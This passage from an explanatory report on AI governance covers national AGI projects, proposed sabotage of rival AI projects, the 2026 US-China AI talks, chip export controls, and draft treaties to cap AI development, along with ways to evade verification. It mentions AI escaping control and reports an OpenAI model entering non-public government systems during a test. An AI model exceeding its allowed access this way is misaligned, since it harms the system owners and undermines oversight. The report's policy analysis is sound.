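A government could reduce the danger by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by restricting the project's right to lobby and make money. Forethought doubts that such rules would hold, because the project could ignore them once it became powerful enough.

Aschenbrenner fears a coup too, but by the head of a private lab. He would rather rely on the constitution, the courts and officers who refuse illegal orders, which have kept the American military in check for centuries. He points out that nobody tries to control the government's nuclear weapons by giving several companies their own arsenals. This is a good argument against leaving superintelligence to chief executives, but it is less reassuring about presidents. Those safeguards restrain a president partly because he needs thousands of people to carry out an order.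 Aschenbrenner writes in a footnote that a lab chief could stage a coup without the staff's cooperation, since AI would have replaced most of them by then, but a president in charge of the same AI would need just as little cooperation.

Hastings-Woodhouse mostly leaves the concentration of power out of her study, though she wants a plan for stopping a coup by people within the project. The board she proposes could block the training or use of a technically unsafe model, but it would not decide what the government does with a safe one. If the project absorbed every frontier lab, there would also be no company left to refuse the Pentagon, as Anthropic did over mass domestic surveillance.

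The weight this objection deserves depends on how large the other risks are. Forethought puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% might reasonably accept more danger of dictatorship in return for an end to the domestic race, if a merger would make the AI safer. Forethought says it could be wrong if governments can secure only one project, or if regulation fails to restrain several projects. It thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. One compromise would confine the central project to pretraining and safety tests, and let competing companies develop its models into products.

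### Sabotage by rivals

Rival states might not let the project finish. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that China would face American domination if an American project succeeded and an AI that nobody controls if it failed. China would therefore try to disable the project first, and the United States would do the same to a Chinese one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war, and think it already describes relations between the two countries.

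A rival would begin by spying on the project. It could then use insiders or hackers to corrupt the training so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling or power supply of the data centres and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centres themselves. Building them underground would take three to five times as long, raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars and still leave the project vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

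Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states make this standoff safer by agreeing on what each step of escalation means, building data centres far from cities and admitting inspectors. They most want to deter fully automated AI research, which they think could compress a decade of progress into a year. If they are right, the secrecy and fortification that supporters want from a national project would make it more dangerous, because a rival could hardly tell the project from a bid for dominance.

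Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Everyone can see a missile launch and knows who is responsible, whereas AI improves gradually, with no obvious point at which to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that countries can't reliably observe each other's progress. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state can rebuild a damaged data centre, move the training elsewhere or threaten to retaliate. In 2018 the United States suggested that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war.

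*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises another objection. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. For example, if a project costs 1, success is worth 10, and sabotage does no harm beyond destroying the project, then the project is worth trying unless sabotage succeeds more than 90% of the time.

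Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. It relies on disabling a project before it succeeds, so retaliation doesn't have to be guaranteed, and the victim doesn't even have to know who was responsible. They say most forecasts put months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence, which leaves time to act. A state determined to race would still have to spend heavily on defences, which would slow it down. They also note that vague threats can work, since the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid.

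Their reply makes a better case that sabotage can delay a project than that it can deter one. An attack that looks like an ordinary bug can set a project back, but the target won't recognize it as a warning to stop. An attack obvious enough to serve as a warning is also more likely to start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this trade-off will get worse, because large projects may become so resistant to hacking that missiles are the only threat left. Two RAND proposals try to avoid relying on such threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States more resilient, while Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint.

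There are some precedents for sabotage. In 1943 Allied saboteurs wrecked a plant in Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, but the two sides were already at war. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, then let it go ahead, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Soviet Union never tried to destroy the Manhattan Project because it was learning so much from it through espionage. Stealing a rival's research closes the gap with far less risk of war than sabotaging it. If China steals from an American AGI project as Stalin did from the Manhattan Project, both countries could end up with much the same AI.

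## The US–China talks on superintelligence

In 2026 the United States and China began to negotiate over AI, which is the alternative to stealing from or sabotaging each other's projects. They have agreed to keep talking and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. An American official says they have also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. Neither government has agreed to slow AI development.

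### Three summits

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). They signed nothing there. In September, the chips Washington had licensed for China still weren't being shipped, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

The first session took place in September, shortly before Xi visited Washington. It was part of a round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade consultations provide a regular setting for the dialogue, but a tariff dispute could interrupt it, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

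After the White House summit of 24 September, the US and Chinese governments published nearly identical sentences about AI, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Their accounts differed much more after the leaders met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| | American account | Chinese account | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meeting again by November | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meeting again in November | The agenda |
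| Incident channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Who staffs it, which incidents count, what follows a warning |
| Minimum guardrails (November) | Both leaders favour them | Absent from the official report | What "minimum" means |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Both leaders agreed | The official report has only a general call for human control | Which decisions, and how much involvement |

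None of this is a treaty, and neither side faces a penalty for ignoring it. The dialogue and the channel are the firmest items because both governments announced them, but the two governments use different terms for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text kept "AI". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the dialogue's American title doesn't mean that it is about machines far more capable than people.

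The Shenzhen meeting lasted about an hour. Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi both wanted at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The official Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), doesn't mention guardrails. According to the report, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation on farm goods, energy and super intelligence.

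The evidence for the military agreement is an interview that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A missile defence system that fires by itself at an incoming rocket would break the first rule but probably not the second. It is also unclear whether a person who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice counts as involved. By contrast, both governments announced the much narrower agreement that Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

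The dialogue was due to meet again in November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as forthcoming, and neither government seems to have reported one since. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". The plan could include AI. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

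### What each government wants

Trump's statements about AI depend on his audience. In September he told Xi that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate on it, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). Earlier that month he had told reporters in Ireland that "Whoever wins with AI wins", quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In Shenzhen he said he would not allow strong regulations that suppress the technology. An incident channel is consistent with all three remarks because it restricts no American company.

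The United States also has reason to talk because, as former American officials told Chow, the talks offer valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China's negotiators presumably know this, so they have a reason to say little.

Xi called for human control of AI at both summits. In Washington he also said the two countries should develop their own strengths instead of guarding against each other, which sounds like a complaint about American chip controls. He risks little by making such appeals, since a general slowdown would also hold back the leading country's labs.

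Both governments would suffer if an AI escaped control. But Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that they find it very difficult to take aggressive action together, because both have proclaimed AI's value in global competition.

### Chip controls

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Trump loosened the policy in December 2025 by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. On 16 November 2026, three days before he met Xi in Shenzhen, the department tightened it again. The new restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power they could not buy. On 24 November Caixin reported that Washington had blacklisted Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies, one of them linked to Alibaba.

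Bessent said the H200 remained the best chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to build their own. He thought those companies were probably many years behind. If so, the export controls help to preserve the American lead, and a country with a longer lead can devote more time to safety without falling behind.

The controls also make an agreement harder to reach. China is unlikely to accept limits on its AI from a government that is trying to hold it back anyway. The United States could offer to relax the controls in exchange, but the small number of orders suggests that offering more H200s would gain little in return. Better chips would be a stronger offer, but a more dangerous one if the agreement later collapsed. The controls also have a longer-term drawback, because any future limit on computing power would depend on knowing how much China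 has. American officials can estimate this partly because they know what Nvidia sells, and they will know less as China relies more on its own chips.

### Whether the side that slows down loses

Before the incidents of 2026, Amodei had little hope of a joint halt. He argued in an essay that authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies stopped, because AI is so valuable to them and nobody could enforce a deal. Bessent likewise told CNBC that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to stay ahead.

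The argument is partly right. Suppose American labs are nine months ahead and cut their speed in half, while Chinese labs continue at full speed. The gap shrinks by half a month every month and closes after 18 months. In that time the American labs make nine months of progress, so they delay the frontier by nine months. If they slow down by only a quarter, the gap takes 36 months to close, but the delay is still nine months. A country that slows down alone can therefore delay the frontier only by the length of its lead before it falls behind.

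This assumes that Chinese labs' progress doesn't depend on American labs. If Chinese labs learn from American research and train on the answers of American models, as Anthropic has accused some of them of doing, slowing American labs would slow Chinese labs too.

| Chinese speed while American labs run at half speed | Time until China draws level | Delay to the frontier by then |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 18 months | 9 months |
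| Three-quarters | 36 months | 18 months |
| Half | Never | Grows by half a month every month |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, but even in the first row, a leader can slow down for a while without losing. Fear of China is therefore a poor reason to reject Anthropic's 14-day waits, though it is a better reason to reject a multi-year slowdown that China doesn't join.

China is already behind, so slowing down alone would only put it further behind. A joint slowdown would also lengthen the American lead in time. If both countries halved their speed, Chinese labs would need 18 months to make the progress that now takes them nine, so a nine-month American lead would double. China could reasonably ask for something in return for agreeing.

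The argument also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first will control it. If it escapes, coming second is no worse than coming first, so a side that expects this has much less reason to fear falling behind.

### Warning of an accident

Coordination with authoritarian governments was the last step of Amodei's September plan. The agreements he had in mind were, from least to most restrictive, bans on narrow dangerous uses, shared testing before release, and a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. The incident channel is less restrictive than any of these because it forbids nothing, but it could still prevent a war.

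EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, during an internal exercise in June, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers, China might have taken the intrusion for an American attack. Christopher LaRoche warned of this kind of mistake in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, because the two governments have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond.

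The precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's most important letters. The two governments agreed on a direct line the following June, and it was working by the end of August. It carried typed messages rather than speech, which left less room for mistranslation. Setting it up took only ten months because neither side had to admit inspectors, disclose secrets or believe what it read.

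The hotline proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israel attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship, not to join the war. An AI channel could carry the same kind of message, but only if the government sending it knew what had happened, as Johnson did. OpenAI took days to connect the July break-in at Hugging Face to its own testing, and the US government could not have warned anyone about the lab's role before then. The channel therefore depends on labs reporting quickly to their governments.

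Crisis communication also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. To address this wider problem, the two countries also agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

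### Banning a few dangerous uses

By Bessent's account of the military agreement, the two countries are at most partway to the first rung, a ban on a narrow use of AI. The agreement would require people to approve major attacks, but China has not confirmed the wording and neither side has said how it would check compliance. Still, neither government has much reason to let software start a war without its approval. A ban on using AI to design biological weapons would have similar support, since an epidemic could spread to the country that started it.

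The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 shows what such a rule needs. In the 1960s the two navies often harassed each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and the navies signed it in May 1972 after two rounds of negotiation. The agreement prohibited captains from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and required them to signal their intentions when manoeuvring close by. Naval officers met every year to review complaints.

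The agreement had no inspectors, because the crew of a threatened ship could see a breach and photograph it. Each navy could also retaliate in kind. The agreement took four years from proposal to signature, mostly because Moscow was slow to agree to talks. Dangerous encounters then became much less common.

A similar rule might forbid either country to use AI agents to attack the other's power grid or hospitals. The victim would probably notice an attack but might not know who was behind it. The US and China also have a worse record with such rules than the US and the Soviet Union had. They agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015, yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. Rules against dangerous behaviour work when both sides want to avoid an accident, but less well when one side is using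 the danger to drive the other away.

### Testing before release

Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Bessent expected pre-release checks to be on the November agenda, according to EconoTimes, but China's summary of the dialogue did not list them.

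This would be harder than banning a few uses because each country would have to share information with the other. A government could share its test questions without revealing how its own models scored, but the other side may learn something from good questions about hacking or pathogens. Sharing the scores would reveal how far its labs had got. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could prevent even that.

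The United States would gain a lot from reliable Chinese tests, since it cannot recall the open-weight models that Chinese labs release. In return, China would want assurance about American models that can hack its systems. Washington could not promise much at present, because the scheme Trump created in June for labs to share models before release is voluntary, and he opposes strong regulation. China already makes companies register generative AI services before offering them to the public, and it could add safety tests to that procedure. An American law requiring tests would protect Americans and also give the country's negotiators something to offer.

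### A speed limit

A limit on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest commitment for both governments, because it would restrict the work that each lab expects to give it the largest advantage, and outsiders could not see a breach inside a lab. A country that secretly let its best model design the next one might gain a decisive lead before anyone found out.

The nearest precedent is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). President Johnson proposed limits on missiles in January 1967. The talks began in November 1969, after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia had delayed them, and ended with two agreements in May 1972. One restricted missile defences, and the other broadly froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The process took more than five years from proposal to agreements, whereas Amodei wrote in September that AI agents might be able to take over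 the internet within six to twelve months.

By the time the US–Soviet arms talks began, the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in land-based missiles, so a freeze no longer meant staying permanently behind. The resulting agreement even allowed it more launchers than the United States, which had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. China, by contrast, is behind in AI, and it has long refused to negotiate limits on its much smaller nuclear arsenal. It might prefer an agreement that let it build up to a common ceiling while American labs waited to one that made both sides wait equally, but Washington would be very hard to persuade.

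SALT limited launchers because satellites could count them, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Nobody could see how many warheads a missile carried, so the 1972 freeze left warheads out, and both countries then added thousands of them. A limit on chips would have the same gap, since better algorithms let a lab do more with each chip. A speed limit would be meant to close that gap by restricting the research itself, but satellites cannot show which model a lab is using for research. The two countries would need monitors inside each other's labs, or some technical substitute. The Soviet Union did not accept American inspectors at its missile sites until the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, fifteen years after the first SALT agreements.

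## A treaty that caps or halts development

Large data centres are easier to monitor than the research inside them, so several proposals limit computing power. The strictest would stop the training of more capable general-purpose models, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to cap or halt AI development in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They accept that governments are not ready to sign it. They argue that no other industry would tolerate even a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that a text should be ready in case leaders come to apply the same standard to AI.

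### The draft, article by article

Article I commits each member not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone in its territory from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how close a given model is to superintelligence, so the later articles restrict the work that leads towards it.

Article III makes the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Each can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the treaty day to day. The head of that body can change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Other countries can join the treaty without getting a vote.

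Article IV limits training, measured in arithmetic operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No restriction |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer submits its code and data, uses only approved techniques, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Over 10²⁴ | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
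| Over 10²³, on a model older than the treaty | Forbidden |

The Chinese lab DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, three times the limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded it. The treaty would let people keep using those models but not retrain them on a large scale.

Under Article V, any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. Owners keep their chips, though they may have to move small clusters into larger, monitored buildings. The article gives countries 120 days to find and declare every such cluster. An appendix sets a more realistic schedule, in which clusters of more than 10,000 chips are monitored from the first day but countries have two years to bring the smallest under monitoring.

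Articles VI and VII cover chip factories and the use of chips. Members may not sell AI chips to non-members, and inspectors stay at declared sites to check that the chips are running existing models, not training new ones. If the inspectors can't tell, the owner must switch the chips off.

Article VIII restricts research, because better methods would let a developer do more within the same limit. The restrictions cover more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. Work on a specific application such as drug discovery would stay legal. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers.

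Article X offers asylum to whistleblowers and lets members ask for inspections of suspicious sites. If the Executive Council agrees, a country has to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Because the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory.

Article XI gives a member accused of cheating five days to explain itself. The council can then call for sanctions or order the member to give up hardware. If that fails, Article XII lets any member sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities of a country that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that country has joined the treaty. The other members promise not to retaliate.

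Under the last three articles, the technical body tests new models to see whether the limits need tightening, and the council can amend the treaty. The treaty has no end date. A country can leave with a year's notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

### Plan A, and a cap on electricity

The AI Futures Project, known for a 2025 scenario in which AI wipes out humanity, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. In this plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a forecast.

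Plan A begins with a temporary halt. According to an unofficial *Executive summary*, both countries declare their chips and the world stops all new training. Training then resumes on condition that the labs publish their algorithms, though not their model weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two governments raise a ceiling on capabilities together from the early 2030s. They stop again in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the best human experts, and put huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. The second pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

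The AI Futures Project calls a full halt Plan S. Lifland, who wants to pause American AI research before negotiating, would accept either plan and cites the draft treaty as an example of Plan S. But he and his colleagues think even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade. Arms agreements often do not last. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after three years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. If a halt is going to collapse anyway, they argue, it is better to have used the time to build AIs that can help with alignment. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody knows how hard alignment is, and that leaders can shorten a long halt if alignment turns out to be easy.

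Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger proposed a much simpler approach, in which the United States and China would limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. In Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, he argues that recursive self-improvement depends so heavily on new capacity that even a coarse limit would delay it significantly. He also argues that AI companies would benefit, since their customers are years away from making full use of current models.

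| | Draft treaty | Plan A | Wenger's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training runs, undeclared clusters and research | Capabilities, through a ceiling that rises | Power for new data centres |
| For how long | No end date, potentially decades | Until about 2040, or longer if alignment is unsolved | Not specified |
| Research on better algorithms | Largely forbidden | Legal if published, though governments can ban dangerous methods | Unrestricted |
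| Penalty for a breach | Sanctions, then force | Destruction of the violator's data centres | Not specified |

Wenger's cap would be the easiest to check and would restrict the least. If an H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, one gigawatt of existing data centres could power about 700,000 of them, enough to reach the draft treaty's training limit in 24 minutes. Companies could also get more computing from the same electricity by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. The cap would slow the growth of the largest training runs, but it couldn't stop a lab from using the data centres it already has to automate its research.

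### Finding the chips and checking their use

All three proposals require finding chips, and the first two also require knowing what the chips are doing. Inspectors could combine six kinds of evidence.

1. **Production records.** Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies dominate the fast memory these chips need. Sales records should therefore show who first bought most of the world's AI chips. The records exist, but the companies would have to open them to inspectors, and so would China's own chipmakers.
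2. **A chip registry.** Owners declare the location, type and serial numbers of their chips, and officials compare the declarations with the sales records. This takes new laws rather than new technology. Smuggled chips are the main gap. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have reached China this way.
3. **Satellites and power data.** A site with more than 10,000 H100s usually has its own substation and gives off a lot of heat. Intelligence agencies can already look for both. A state might disguise a data centre as an aluminium smelter, which uses a similar amount of power, so inspectors would visit smelters too.
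4. **Inspection.** Inspectors count the chips and install cameras. They can also limit the speed of the cables between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, or repeat some of the declared computations to see whether they get the same result. Most of the equipment exists, but inspectors have yet to show that it works against a state determined to cheat.
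5. **On-chip mechanisms.** Future chips could report how much computing they had done and what kind of training it was for without revealing the model's weights, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). Scher and colleagues expect mechanisms that could withstand a capable state to take two to five years to develop.
6. **Whistleblowers.** A secret project needs engineers and builders, any of whom might talk. Some countries already protect people who report violations of AI law, but an engineer on a Chinese military project would need a way out of the country.

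Scientific advisers wrote in the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that verifying the amount, use and location of computing power is possible now or will be soon. But *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of Plan A, points out that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems don't exist yet and core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule.

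Time is a bigger obstacle than money. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put the initial hardware at less than $10 billion and the extra cost of each new data centre at 1% or less. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology for Plan A to take one or two years, and in July Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. Governments could start work before they have a treaty. The think tank IFP wants the United States to build a fully verifiable data centre, fund research on verification and have its intelligence agencies monitor computing power abroad.

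### Sixteen chips for two years

The draft treaty lets anyone own 16 H100s without declaring them. Each chip can do 1,980 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision, but Scher and colleagues assume that training uses only half of that capacity, or 990 trillion. An undeclared cluster of 16 chips would therefore do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and could break the training limit of 10²⁴ operations, but only after about two years.

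It would reach the limit for retraining older models much sooner, in 73 days. This matters because anyone can download the weights of some very capable models and retrain them.

A larger hidden cluster would be much faster. The last column below shows a run of 10²⁷ operations, which is a thousand times the limit and perhaps closer to what it takes to train a frontier model today.

| Hidden cluster | 10²³ operations | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
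|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 73 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 28 hours | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 hours | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 117 days |

A country with 10,000 chips could exceed the training limit in little more than the 24 hours it has to admit inspectors. But a breach would not usually be a disaster, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they consider dangerous. The same cluster would need more than three years for a run at that level, which gives intelligence agencies a reasonable chance of finding the cluster. A low limit is therefore worth having even if some violators are not caught.

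### Falling costs

That safety margin shrinks as AI becomes more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of using a model, and some of the fall comes from cheaper chips, so it doesn't directly show how quickly the computing needed for training is falling. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate that the computing needed for training falls threefold each year.

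The next table shows how long 16 H100s would need to train a model as good as one that takes 10²⁴ operations when the treaty is signed. The last column is a pessimistic case in which training improves as fast as Epoch AI's measure of cost.

| Years after signing | Threefold a year | Thirteenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 731 days | 731 days |
| 1 | 244 days | 56 days |
| 2 | 81 days | 4 days |
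| 3 | 27 days | 8 hours |

To keep the same protection, the treaty would have to lower the declaration limit from 16 chips to one after about two and a half years at the slower rate, or 13 months at the faster one. Inspectors would then have to look for gaming computers. A cap on computing power alone can therefore maintain that protection for a few years, but not for decades.

Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but include it for this reason. If the ban works, the first row of the table will stay roughly accurate for much longer. The ban would probably slow progress considerably, because most researchers want to work legally and publish. It is less likely to stop progress altogether. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed for training about sevenfold, and a few people with ordinary hardware might find an equally good idea.

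Plan A instead aims to finish before falling costs make verification impossible. It caps what models can do, and governments can adjust the cap as training gets cheaper. But they would have to judge capabilities accurately, and Scher and colleagues chose to limit computing partly because nobody can predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

### After the first training run

A limit on training also misses much of what labs now do with their chips. Labs use a growing share of their computing power after pretraining. Some of it goes to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, and some to letting finished models run for longer before answering. Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers, so it is harder than pretraining to distinguish from ordinary use, and slow cables between chips would hinder it less.

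The draft treaty restricts retraining old models but not running them. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem, writing that it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an old one is doing dangerous research. In August 2025 they didn't think existing models were capable enough for this to matter much. By May 2026, however, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code.

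This weakens the research ban in particular. Inspectors can interview 5,000 people, but a government could assign the banned research to thousands of copies of a legal model on legal chips, which would not defect as a human researcher might. To prevent this, inspectors would have to know something about what each data centre's models are working on. Labs already screen requests for signs of bioweapons work, but screening a rival government's AI research would be far more intrusive. Scher and colleagues reply that this is a reason to stop soon, because each more capable model makes a halt harder to check.

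Plan A handles this somewhat better because it opens research clusters to outside scrutiny while keeping customers' conversations private. Kokotajlo also suggests a rule that a country could adopt alone, under which labs would have to use, for example, 80% of their computing power to serve customers and no more than 20% for research. The quota would limit research with old models as well as new ones, and inspectors would need to know only which group of chips was doing which job. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own labs first and then invite China to match it.

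### Hidden sites and the record of the IAEA

Wenger cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, as a precedent for inspection. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material, and were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. He compares gigawatt data centres to declared reactors, and tracking chips to accounting for uranium. The IAEA monitors more than 700 facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras.

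Its inspectors have been good at catching false accounts of declared material. In 1992 they analysed samples from North Korea and found that the country had misreported its plutonium. But when they asked to visit two suspected waste sites the following year, North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. It left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors have been much worse at finding undeclared nuclear work than at checking what states declare. During the 1980s they regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear centre and reported nothing wrong, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret bomb programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. The world learned how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War. An Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and in 2007 Israel bombed a Syrian reactor that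 the IAEA had never inspected.

An AI treaty would therefore depend on spies and informers as well as inspectors, and the draft provides for both. Large data centres are easier to spot than a centrifuge hall, but small ones are not. Scher and colleagues think 100,000 chips in one place would be easy to find, and 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect a cluster of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

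According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. A country that trained a dangerous AI on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate supports a ten-year treaty more strongly than a fifty-year one. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

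Someone evading a treaty could also spread training over thousands of ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the largest successful distributed run reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, even with AI chips, and that training a frontier model this way would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. This is a good defence of Plan A, which only has to stop models near the frontier. It helps the draft treaty less, because if a frontier run takes 10²⁷ operations, a run at 0.1% of that scale would still use 10²⁴.

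### Threats of force

The draft's most controversial provision allows states to bomb data centres. Scher and colleagues defend it by arguing that states already use force this way, citing the Israeli and US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and that a written rule makes the consequences clearer and abuse less likely. They allow force only as a last resort and rule out conquest and regime change.

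The rule could bind only the countries that signed it, and a non-member could retaliate. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that right applies to armed attacks, and many lawyers would not count a training run as one. Force is also much more plausible against a small state than against the United States or China, which together have most of the world's AI chips.

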